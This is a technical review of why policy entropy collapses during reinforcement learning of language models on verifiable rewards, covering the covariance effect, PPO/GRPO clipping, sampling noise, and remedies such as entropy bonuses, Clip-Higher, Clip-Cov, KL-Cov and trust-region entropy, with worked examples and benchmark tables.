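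$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\,A(a)\big)$$

Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens have high advantages, and rises when rare tokens do.

Suppose a model chooses between two possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and receives a reward of 1 for the correct one. The entropy of this distribution is 0.325, using natural logarithms here and below.

| | Likely token correct | Rare token correct |
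|---|---|---|
| Value of the state | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Advantage of the likely token | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Advantage of the rare token | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Covariance | +0.198 | −0.198 |
| Entropy after one step with $\eta = 0.1$ | 0.306 | 0.345 |

The average advantage is 0 in both columns, so the covariance is the average of log-probability times advantage. In the first column that is $0.9 \times (-0.105) \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (-2.303) \times (-0.9) \approx 0.198$. The ordinary policy gradient gives covariances with the same signs but a magnitude of only about 0.036, because the factor $\pi(a)$ shrinks the rare token's update.

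The example also shows why entropy falls on average. If the model's confidence is accurate, the likely token is correct in nine such states out of ten. The average covariance is then $0.9 \times 0.198 - 0.1 \times 0.198 \approx 0.158$, so entropy falls overall even though it rises in one state out of ten. It would stay level only if the likely token were wrong half the time.

Cui and colleagues tested the ordinary-gradient version on Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO without clipping and treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance and the rate of entropy loss followed similar curves, starting high and then settling at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was higher on easy problems, where the model's confidence is a better guide to correctness. The similarity between the curves supports the predicted direction of the effect more strongly than its predicted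 size.

### A small difference between large opposing effects

The overall covariance is small because positive and negative values across tokens mostly cancel. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance of 0.003 per token. The half of the tokens with the highest values averaged 0.152, so the other half must have averaged about −0.146. The top 0.02 percent of all tokens averaged 5.65.

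Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the same competition over time in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. They estimated how much each token's update would raise or lower entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and summed the estimates at each step. The entropy-lowering updates clearly outweighed the entropy-raising ones during the first 50 steps, when entropy dropped from about 0.25 to nearly 0. The sum then approached zero as entropy leveled off.

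Estimates for single tokens are harder to get right. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, object that the covariance estimate assumes equal entropy across the prompts in a batch. The derivation above does not need this assumption, because it compares each token with the average in its own state. Cui and colleagues introduce the assumption when they score individual tokens by comparing their log-probabilities with the average over the whole batch.

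Suppose a state has two equally probable tokens. Each has a log-probability of −0.69, which is also the average for that state, so a small increase in either one's probability leaves entropy unchanged to first order. But if the token is compared with a batch average of −0.3, it looks rare, and rewarding it appears to raise entropy.

Hao and colleagues compared both estimates with the actual change in entropy during GRPO training on three models. The rank correlation was between 0.04 and 0.08 for the batch-based estimate and between 0.61 and 0.72 for their own, which uses each state's entropy and accounts for clipping. This is strong evidence against using the batch-based score to pick out individual tokens, as Clip-Cov and KL-Cov do, but not against the covariance formula within a state. Their estimate is also imperfect, with a linear correlation of only about 0.4. One likely reason is that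 it treats each logit as independently adjustable, while in a real network all the logits depend on the same weights.

### Correct responses and wrong ones

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and most of those tokens are likely ones, because the model samples likely tokens more often. When a response is correct, the update mainly makes likely tokens even more likely, which tends to lower entropy. When a response is wrong, the update mainly moves probability from likely tokens to the alternatives, which tends to raise it. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse.

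One experiment tested how the sign of a token's advantage affects entropy by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only some of the tokens. Entropy was 0.015 when training used only tokens with non-negative advantages, and 0.884 when it used only tokens with non-positive advantages. Ordinary GRPO gave 0.018. Hao and colleagues found the same contrast in a similar comparison.

The result is surprising because, for any one prompt, rewarding correct responses and penalizing wrong ones push the policy in the same direction on average. Any probability that correct responses gain as a group must come from wrong responses, so with unlimited samples and no clipping, the two kinds of training would have similar effects.

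The difference arises because real training samples only a handful of responses per prompt. Rewarding a correct response lowers the probability of the responses the model did not sample, including other correct ones, while penalizing a wrong response raises it. Repeated updates on the same batch strengthen both effects, and clipping alters them. The experiment is good evidence that positive advantages drive the collapse in practice, but the average gradient alone does not explain it.

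In the worked example, if the likely token is correct, penalizing the rare wrong one lowers entropy too. Negative advantages therefore raise entropy only if they fall mostly on likely tokens.

### How clipping changes the balance

The clipping range in PPO and GRPO is often symmetric, at 0.8 to 1.2 times a token's old probability, but rare and likely tokens reach its limits at very different speeds.

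Raising the logit of a token with probability 0.01 by 0.2 lifts its probability to about 0.0122. The ratio of new to old probability is then 1.22, which is above the upper limit of 1.2, so clipping stops any further gain. The same change lifts a token from 0.90 to only 0.917, a ratio of 1.02. A token at 0.90 can never reach the limit, because its probability would have to be 1.08. The upper limit therefore mostly blocks increases in rare tokens with positive advantages, the updates that would raise entropy.

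The lower limit has the opposite effect. A rare token with a negative advantage soon drops to 80 percent of its old probability. Clipping then stops training from pushing the probability closer to zero, which would lower entropy further.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it for a simplified softmax policy in which one token holds most of the probability. They then tested this in Qwen2.5-3B. From checkpoints at several stages of training, they made one ordinary update and copied the model and the optimizer's internal state. They gave each copy a second update on the same data with neither limit, one limit or both. In that single update, the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. Only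 the clipping differed between the copies, so this is direct evidence that clipping caused the changes in entropy.

The effects built up in longer runs by Jin and colleagues. Entropy ended at 0.018 with the default clipping limits of 0.2 on both sides, at 0.067 with both limits removed, and at 0.539 with only the upper limit raised, to 0.28. Raising the upper limit, a change called Clip-Higher, kept far more entropy than removing clipping because the lower limit still protected rare tokens.

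Entropy can collapse even without clipping. The ratio equals 1 at the first update on a batch, so clipping has no effect when each batch gets only one update. Xu and colleagues found that entropy still fell to nearly zero in that case, much as it did with eight updates per batch. Jin and colleagues found a bigger difference, with entropy ending at 0.118 with one update per batch and 0.018 with four. The learning rate may explain why the results differ, because Xu and colleagues list a rate 2.8 times as high for their one-update runs. Jin and colleagues also report lower entropy after training on smaller or less varied sets of problems.

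### Training on coin flips

Random rewards let researchers study clipping without any influence from correctness. If a coin flip decides whether a response gets 1 or 0, a token's advantage is unrelated to its probability. Their covariance is then 0 on average, so the formula predicts no change in entropy.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens at any point in training.

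They give two reasons why the covariance formula misses this. It leaves out clipping, and it ignores second-order effects, which remain when the first-order change averages to zero. Without clipping, their formula for the average change is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -c\,\Phi(\pi)\,\eta^2$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the number of responses, and $\Phi$ (phi) depends on how unequal the probabilities are. For two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$,

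$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2p)\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is positive when $p$ lies between 0.176 and 0.824, so random updates lower entropy there. Outside that range they raise it.

Suppose a coin flip decides whether the gap between two tokens' logits rises or falls by 1. If the tokens start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, either result makes one token more likely than the other, and entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.582. If they start at 0.9 and 0.1, entropy becomes either 0.166 or 0.542. The average is 0.354, slightly above the initial 0.325, because the entropy of an already confident policy can rise further than it can fall.

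Park and colleagues found the same pattern with random rewards on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Entropy fell with equal clipping limits and rose when they removed the upper limit. It also fell with equal limits in small Llama and OLMo models. With real rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, entropy still fell without the upper limit, but by less. Rewarding correct answers and clipping can therefore each lower entropy without the other.

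Accuracy did not follow entropy in these experiments. When Chen and colleagues turned clipping off, entropy rose, and training with random rewards often improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With clipping on, accuracy sometimes declined. But clipping still served its original purpose of preventing destructive updates. Without it, the accuracy of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent, then dropped sharply when gradients exploded around step 150.

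### Can sampling noise alone cause the collapse?

Any method that trains a model on its own samples adds some randomness at each step. Huang, Yan and colleagues argued in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (October 2026) that this noise lowers entropy over many updates, even if the average update is zero. In their simplest case, they gave every response a reward of 1, whether it was right or wrong, so the model repeatedly imitated samples of its own output. Entropy fell, and it also fell when they gave every response a reward of −1.

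If noise causes the fall in entropy, the effect is not specific to PPO or GRPO, but its strength still depends on the algorithm. In one set of reinforcement learning runs, methods with a noise-reducing baseline lost entropy more slowly.

The proof requires entropy to be concave along every possible update, meaning that equal moves in opposite directions must lower entropy on average. For two tokens, this is the same condition as $\Phi > 0$. It holds when their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 but fails at 0.9 and 0.1, where noise raises average entropy. Entropy also rose in the unclipped coin-flip runs of Chen and colleagues, where the updates averaged to zero. Noise can therefore raise or lower entropy, depending on the policy, and the theorem does not show that collapse is inevitable.

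Huang, Yan and colleagues also identify a way for entropy to fall without any loss of variety among correct answers. If $\rho$ (rho) is the probability of a correct response, the entropy over whole responses is

$$H = h(\rho) + \rho\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-\rho)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $h(\rho)$ is the uncertainty about whether the response will be correct, and the other two entropies measure the variety within each group. In their experiments, wrong responses were usually several times as varied as correct ones. Suppose the two entropies are 40 and 10. Raising accuracy from 25 to 75 percent reduces their weighted average from 32.5 to 17.5, even though neither group has become less varied, and $h(\rho)$ is the same at both accuracies. Some of the fall is therefore a direct result of making fewer mistakes. The formula describes whole responses, so it does not say how much of a measured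 fall in average entropy per token has this cause.

### Which causes depend on pretraining

The covariance effect occurs in both settings. Its derivation assumes a softmax policy and a policy-gradient update but nothing about language, so it also applies to a game-playing agent choosing among buttons. Robot controllers usually draw continuous motor commands from a bell curve, which needs a different formula.

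Pretraining changes how soon entropy starts to fall. A controller with random weights gives its actions nearly equal probabilities, so $\log \pi(a)$ hardly varies and the covariance begins near zero. A pretrained model begins with strong preferences that are often correct. These preferences make fine-tuning efficient, but they also make the covariance positive, so entropy falls from the first step.

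The direction of the clipping effect depends more directly on a peaked distribution. Park and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a single token had at least 90 percent of the probability in 78 percent of states before reinforcement learning, and in 92 percent after 360 steps. They then trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B network with random initial weights on random rewards. Clipping almost never occurred with the usual limits of 0.2, so they tightened them to 0.02. The network's entropy varied by less than 0.0001 over 30 passes through the data, whichever limit they removed.

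The experiment supports the claim that the bias is absent when the policy is close to uniform. Park and colleagues conclude more broadly that the bias is specific to reinforcement learning on language models, but a game controller's policy also becomes peaked as it learns, and the same argument about rare actions reaching the upper clipping limit first would then apply. A language model's policy is peaked from the start, so the choice of clipping limits matters as soon as a batch gets its second update.

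## Whether falling entropy does harm, and which remedies work

A controller with random starting weights has to discover good behavior by trial and error, so if its actions become less random too early, it can get permanently stuck with a poor policy. A language model can already solve many problems when reinforcement learning begins, and part of its entropy comes from varied wrong answers, which training is supposed to remove. A fall in entropy can therefore be a sign of progress or damage, and researchers disagree about which is more common.

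### A law that links entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues made the best-known case for harm. In their runs without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, a simple formula related the policy's entropy $H$ to its accuracy $R$ on test problems:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive and depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, reaching $b-a$ at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues call this value a ceiling because entropy can fall no further to raise accuracy. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$, for example, accuracy is 31 percent at an entropy of 0.5, 47 percent at 0.1 and 50 percent at zero. Once entropy has reached 0.1, further training can add at most about three points.

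Cui and colleagues used the formula and data from only the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models to forecast accuracy over the next 200 steps. The average error was 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Switching from GRPO to two other algorithms did not change the curve.

A good forecast of accuracy from entropy does not show that accuracy rises because entropy falls. Both changed fastest at the start, with 76 percent of the accuracy gain and most of the drop in entropy coming in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Two quantities that level off together will often fit a smooth curve. Rising accuracy may also cause the drop in entropy, since making fewer mistakes can itself lower entropy.

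A better test of the ceiling is to keep entropy high and see whether accuracy still improves. Jin and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using an adjustable entropy bonus to return entropy to roughly its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, kept rising and ended at 34.0 percent, compared with 31.4 percent for ordinary GRPO, so the improvement did not require lower entropy. But the average over five mathematics benchmarks was only 0.4 points higher than with GRPO, so keeping entropy high helped little. Cui and colleagues themselves found no relationship between entropy and accuracy in the runs where they controlled entropy.

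There is also a theoretical reason to worry about low entropy. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proved that for a softmax policy

$$\lVert \nabla J \rVert \le 2H$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $H$ is the entropy summed over a response. A policy with almost no entropy has almost no gradient, so it has nearly stopped learning. Whether that matters depends on where it stopped. A model that answers 17 × 24 with 408 in 95 percent of attempts has little left to learn about that problem, while a model that answers 398 in 99.99 percent of attempts is stuck. Shen's second result covers both cases. It bounds the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward by the size of the gradient divided by a factor proportional to the probability of an optimal response. A strong starting model makes that probability larger, and so makes an early stop less costly.

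### Early collapse in the Skywork experiments

Experiments on a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning give more direct evidence of harm. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their baseline made one gradient update on each batch of 64 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt. When they made two or four updates per batch, by splitting or reusing it, entropy fell very low within a few steps. Test accuracy then stopped improving consistently. The baseline learned more slowly but reached higher final accuracy, scoring 69.2 percent on AIME 2024 after 2,700 steps.

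Extra updates are tempting because they add little training time. Generating responses took about three quarters of the time, so 1,000 steps took 118 hours with four updates, compared with 116 hours with one.

These runs do not isolate the effect of entropy, because the additional updates also use data from an outdated policy. Splitting a batch also makes each update noisier, but He and colleagues ruled out the noise as the main cause. Runs that used equally small batches but made only one update on each kept their entropy and eventually overtook the runs that made several updates.

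To test entropy separately, He and colleagues kept the four updates and added an entropy bonus with a self-adjusting coefficient. Entropy no longer collapsed, and test accuracy improved. Since the number of updates was the same, this is good evidence that the collapse itself had done some of the damage. They show the improvement as a curve without stating its size, so the experiment shows more clearly that the collapse did harm than how much.

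### Fewer problems within reach

Average accuracy can hide another kind of harm. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Trained models had higher pass@$k$ at small $k$, but their base models could overtake them at large $k$. Training had made good solutions easier to sample but had made some problems practically unsolvable.

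Jin and colleagues measured both kinds of performance in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Updates per batch | Final entropy | Accuracy on one attempt (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |

More updates slightly raised single-attempt accuracy and lowered pass@64. Even with four updates, average pass@64 stayed above the base model's, which seems to contradict Yue and colleagues, but that average combines gains and losses. On AIME 2025, pass@64 rose from 33.3 percent before training to 56.7 percent with four updates. On MATH500, it rose from 95.6 percent to 96.8 percent with one update but fell to 90.8 percent with four.

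The pattern also holds across the 19 training variants that Jin and colleagues compared. The ten that ended with an entropy above 0.1 averaged 44.2 percent on a single attempt and 73.6 percent on pass@64. The six that ended below 0.05 averaged 44.0 and 70.0 percent, so they scored 3.6 points lower on pass@64 but almost the same on a single attempt. The size of the pass@64 gap is uncertain because the variants differ in more than entropy, and solving one more AIME problem raises the average pass@64 by 0.7 points.

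### Overconfident answers

Entropy collapse can also make a model's probabilities less informative. Jin and colleagues call a model well calibrated if it gives correct responses a higher probability than wrong ones. Before GRPO training, correct responses had a clearly higher average log-probability per token. After training, both correct and wrong responses had become more probable and the gap between them had narrowed, so a high probability was a weaker sign that a response was correct.

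They then varied the entropy bonus. A negative coefficient, which rewards low entropy, made the overconfidence worse. A coefficient of 0.001 reduced it, and 0.002 reduced it more. These results suggest that entropy contributes to the problem, although GRPO's reward normalization can cause overconfidence too. Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to the text it writes, which may differ from the confidence it expresses in words.

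### Six training objectives compared

If low entropy were harmful in general, methods that preserve more entropy should produce more accurate models. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested this with six objectives on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each model size, the six runs used the same 8,000 problems, optimizer and sampling settings.

Methods that kept more entropy were not consistently more accurate. GTPO, a GRPO variant, had almost no entropy left after a quarter of training. The 3B and 7B models trained with it still solved 61.0 and 71.0 percent of MATH500 problems, compared with 63.8 and 71.8 percent for those trained with GRPO. Among the 3B runs, Clip-Cov, which suppresses some of the updates that lower entropy, ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks.

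However, GTPO did badly when the models had many attempts. Its pass@64 on MATH500 was 85.6 percent for the 3B model and 89.6 percent for the 7B model, the lowest reported at each size. The untrained models reached 92.8 and 94.8 percent. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that very low entropy reduces accuracy only a little on the first attempt but more over 64 attempts.

### Which part of the entropy disappears

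Yu and colleagues explain the mixed results by splitting entropy into parts. The first division is between successful and failed responses. For the average entropy per token, which trainers usually monitor, the formula is

$$H_{\text{token}} = p\,H_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{fail}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of success. Failed responses had the higher token entropy in all 12 cases that Yu and colleagues report. That could simply mean that harder problems produce more uncertainty, so they repeated the comparison on problems where each model had at least eight successes and eight failures. Failed responses again had higher entropy in every case, and the difference was statistically clear in 10. The two exceptions were the GTPO models.

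Making fewer mistakes therefore also lowers the average entropy per token, even if right and wrong answers each stay as varied as before. An entropy bonus could reverse this fall by bringing back wrong answers.

The second division applies to correct responses, after removing those that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning:

$$H_{\text{correct}} = H(\text{strategy}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{strategy})$$

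A model can calculate 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, or by subtracting 3 × 24 from 20 × 24. It loses a real alternative if it stops using one of these strategies, but only rewordings if it always describes the first in the same words.

Yu and colleagues convert the strategy entropy into an effective number of strategies, $e^{H(\text{strategy})}$. Two equally common strategies count as 2. If one of them grows to 90 percent of correct responses, the number drops to 1.38, and the model has retained 69 percent of its original variety. In their experiments, every trained model lost some variety, but most lost only a little. The 3B models retained 83.7 to 99.9 percent, and the 7B models retained 85.9 to 96.2 percent.

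Models that kept more strategies also tended to have a higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 for the six 3B models and 1.0 for the five 7B models with a reported score. Correlations across so few models are weak evidence, especially when one model, GTPO, ranks last on both measures.

The study also had only one run per objective at each model size, so a different random seed might change the ranking. Clip-Cov's 3.3-point lead over GRPO on the 3B model comes mainly from six additional problems on three small competitions. All runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and full training may affect entropy differently. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was valid, with human checks. Yu and colleagues did not measure the entropy of rewordings, so they cannot say how much of the total fall in entropy was harmless standardization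 of wording. Their results show that total entropy is not a reliable guide to accuracy, but they do not establish that lost strategies cause the fall in pass@64.

### When lower entropy raises scores

Some training methods lower entropy on purpose. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used low entropy as the reward, without checking whether the answer was correct. Models from several families improved on mathematics and science benchmarks.

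Training a model to favor its most common answer can raise accuracy when that answer is usually right. Suppose a model is tested on 100 problems. On 70 of them, 60 percent of its attempts are correct. On the other 30, only 10 percent are correct, and one wrong answer dominates. Its accuracy on a single attempt is 45 percent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70 percent without any new knowledge. Pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, falls from nearly 100 percent to 70 because the model no longer produces the right answer to the other 30 problems.

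The same trade-off appears in a less extreme form among the methods that Jin and colleagues tested. Entropy-Adv, which adds an entropy term to the advantage, left the model with an entropy of only 0.017. Its single-attempt accuracy of 45.5 percent was the second highest of the 19 variants, but its pass@64 of 71.0 was among the lower results.

Higher entropy can also be a disadvantage outside the training domain, depending on the task. Jin and colleagues trained only on mathematics and found that, during training, entropy had a rank correlation of −0.89 with accuracy on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. GRPO with four updates per batch scored 12.4 percent on this benchmark, while GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit kept much more entropy and scored 5.9 percent. For instruction following, the correlation was positive, at 0.63.

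### Why the plain entropy bonus transfers poorly

Even where low entropy does harm, an entropy bonus, the usual remedy in control tasks, may not repair it, because the bonus also rewards putting probability on senseless tokens. As in the two-button game, the best one-step policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the action's reward and $\alpha$ is the bonus's coefficient. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the reward is 1 for one correct action and 0 for all others, the best policy chooses the correct action 99.96 percent of the time when there are 10 actions, but only 13 percent of the time when there are 150,000 tokens, because the small probabilities of the many wrong tokens add up.

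Language-model trainers use much smaller coefficients, often around 0.001, and at that size the leak disappears in a single step. But a response contains many steps, each of which can earn entropy, while the reward for a correct answer remains 1. Shen's analysis shows the effect of length. When training with the bonus has nearly converged, the bound on the lost reward includes a bias term:

$$\alpha\,\big(T \log N - \log M\big)$$

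Here $T$ is the length of the response, $N$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $M$ the number of optimal responses. The expression in brackets compares the number of possible responses with the number of optimal ones. For $\alpha = 0.001$, ten actions, 100 steps and one optimal sequence, the term is 0.23. With 150,000 tokens and 1,000 steps, and the other values unchanged, it is 11.9. A policy can lose at most 1 when the reward is 0 or 1, so the second bound is uninformative.

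The bound is too loose to show whether the entropy bonus does damage. Trainers also usually add the bonus to the loss one token at a time, without crediting a token for the entropy of later ones, so they do not optimize exactly the objective in the theorem. Shen also tested the bonus on an artificial task with 100,000 actions. It improved learning when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but did not help when five or fewer were.

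Huang and colleagues tested whether the damage in language models grows with response length, as their argument about accumulating errors implies. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and varied the maximum response length and the strength of the bonus.

With a limit of 32 tokens, entropy bonus coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy, while 0.01 lowered it by 30.0 points. With a limit of 512, even 0.0001 didn't help, and 0.01 lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from the 64.1 percent PPO scored without a bonus to almost zero. On MATH, a set of competition problems, mild bonuses helped at 512 tokens, but every coefficient did harm at 4,096 tokens and above.

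These reversals fit the idea that errors accumulate. But the length limit also changes what the model can write, and the baseline improved with a longer limit, which left less for exploration to add. In the main experiments, with a coefficient of 0.001, the plain bonus changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.2 points on the two reasoning tasks. At that strength, the bonus usually helped little, and the complete breakdown occurred only with a coefficient ten times as large.

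### Skywork's success with an entropy bonus

Experiments by He and colleagues show that the plain entropy bonus can work on long responses. In an early comparison, a coefficient of 0.005 prevented collapse better than 0.001 and led to higher test accuracy. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that whole-vocabulary bonuses generally ruin long reasoning.

A coefficient that worked in other settings was hard to find. In another Skywork experiment, which started from a partly trained model, five coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.01 all failed. The smallest let entropy fall toward zero, and the other four eventually made it rise sharply until the model broke down. With the coefficient fixed at 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one mathematics dataset and rose steadily on another. Cui and colleagues found that 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy, and that 0.01 made entropy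 explode.

This sensitivity arises partly because the bonus continues to act when the reward signal disappears. If all responses to a prompt are correct, GRPO's advantages are zero, but the bonus still pushes the policy toward randomness. The bonus's share of the update grows with the number of such prompts, so He et al. dropped them from each batch.

He and colleagues also replaced the fixed coefficient on the entropy bonus with one that adjusts during training. It starts at zero, rises by 0.005 after each step with entropy below a target of 0.2, and falls by 0.005 after each step with entropy above it. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target. This kept entropy acceptably stable with one or two updates per batch. With four updates, it still prevented collapse and improved accuracy, but entropy fluctuated. They suspect that the bonus was raising the probability of unintended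 tokens across the vocabulary, which is the same fault that Huang and colleagues describe.

Simpler changes also helped. Making one update per batch avoided early collapse but slowed learning. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 during training worked better than sampling at 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At 0.6, entropy started near zero or fell there within about 100 steps, and learning stalled.

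A KL penalty was less useful. Cui and colleagues found that it stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy. In a Skywork run, the penalty pulled the policy back toward the reference model, and AIME 2024 accuracy hardly improved afterward.

### Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

If the tail of the vocabulary is the problem, an entropy bonus can exclude it. Trust region entropy (TRE), Huang and colleagues' method, selects a few plausible tokens at each step. The TRE-K version takes the two most likely tokens, while TRE-P takes the smallest set with a combined probability of at least 99 percent. TRE then rescales the probabilities within the set to sum to 1 and rewards only the entropy of this smaller distribution. When a single token has at least 99 percent of the probability, TRE-P adds no bonus.

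| Accuracy on one attempt (%) | MATH, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0 | 64.1 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| PPO with plain bonus | 56.6 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 72.6 |
| KL-Cov | 58.2 | 66.5 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| TRE-K | 58.3 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| TRE-P | 58.3 | 67.0 | 74.3 | 75.3 |

TRE-P improved on PPO by about one point on MATH and three on Countdown. Including more tokens reduced the gain. On Countdown with the 1.5B model, accuracy fell from 67.0 to 65.7 percent when TRE-P covered 99.9 percent of the probability, and from 66.3 to 65.0 percent when TRE-K used ten tokens instead of two. Both results support the claim that unlikely tokens cause the harm.

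TRE differs from the plain bonus in strength as well as in which tokens it covers, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. TRE multiplies its bonus by the logarithm of the vocabulary size divided by the logarithm of the set size. For a set of two tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, that factor is about 17.

Shen's method, AEnt, is similar: it computes entropy over a fixed share of the most likely tokens and adjusts the coefficient to keep that entropy within a chosen range. In the artificial task, this restricted bonus helped even when five or fewer of the 100,000 actions were optimal. AEnt also outperformed its baselines on several mathematics benchmarks. Both methods adapt the remedy used in control, but they rely on a pretrained model to identify which actions are worth exploring, which a controller with random weights could not do.

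### Changing the updates that remove entropy

Other remedies weaken the updates that reduce randomness, without adding a reward for it. *DAPO* (Qiying Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Clip-Higher, which raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 so that the probabilities of rare tokens can increase more. In the paper's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

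DAPO adds several changes to GRPO one at a time while training Qwen2.5-32B. Ordinary GRPO scored 30 percent on AIME 2024. Ignoring responses that exceeded the length limit raised the score to 36 percent, adding Clip-Higher raised it to 38, and the remaining changes raised it to 50. Clip-Higher thus accounts for two of the 20 percentage points gained, although its share might differ if the changes were added in a different order.

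The best limit depends on the task. In experiments by He and colleagues, upper limits of 0.25 and 0.265 kept entropy from collapsing early and improved test accuracy. At 0.28, entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve.

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, are more selective. Both give each token a score that is high when its log-probability and advantage are both well above, or both well below, the batch average. Clip-Cov picks 0.02 percent of tokens at random from those with high scores and removes them from the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but adds a penalty when their probabilities move away from those under the policy that generated the batch. Cui and colleagues applied this penalty to 0.2 percent of tokens when training the 7B model and 0.02 percent when training the 32B model.

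The table shows the published averages from Cui and colleagues, over seven mathematics benchmarks, beside those from Jin and colleagues, over five.

| | Cui, 7B (%) | Cui, 32B (%) | Jin, 7B, one attempt (%) | Jin, 7B, pass@64 (%) | Jin, final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 0.018 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 0.539 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 0.209 |
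| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 0.197 |

The largest gain here, 6.4 points for KL-Cov on the 32B model, comes mostly from the hardest tests. Accuracy rose from 21.8 to 36.8 percent on AIME 2024 and from 16.2 to 30.8 on AIME 2025, but only from 84.2 to 84.6 on MATH500. Cui and colleagues suggest that exploration can bring out more ability in a larger model because it gained more from pretraining. The published averages differ slightly from the plain means of the seven listed scores, which for the 32B model are 45.2, 46.5, 50.6 and 51.6, though the order is the same.

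Jin and colleagues found no such gain in single-attempt accuracy. But all three remedies improved pass@64, where the harm from low entropy had appeared, by 2.5 to 4.5 points. In the six-objective comparison, KL-Cov scored one point below GRPO on the 3B model and four points above it on the 7B model.

It is also unclear how much the choice of tokens matters. The batch-based score that both methods use poorly predicts a token's effect on entropy. When Jin and colleagues removed a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages, accuracy on one attempt was 44.9 percent, almost the same as with Clip-Cov. But Clip-Cov kept more entropy and scored 2.7 points higher on pass@64, so its selection may still help when a model has many attempts.

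Preserving entropy does not guarantee stable training. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the MATH500 score of the Clip-Cov run on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000 and never recovered. They list 72.8 percent for the step 3,600 checkpoint in their results table and do not explain the difference. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 percent.

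Once nearly every response fails, the rewards in a group are equal and GRPO has no signal to learn from. Clip-Cov can only remove tokens from an update, so it could not reverse the breakdown. One run is not enough to tell whether Clip-Cov caused the breakdown or failed to stop it.

### One remedy for robots and language models

Most of these methods come from work on language models alone. In *Entropy Regularizing Activation*, Kang, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested their method, ERA, on both language models and standard deep reinforcement learning tasks. ERA passes the network's outputs through a function designed to keep the policy's entropy above a chosen minimum. The policy receives no extra reward for being random, so once entropy is above the minimum, training can optimize for the task alone.

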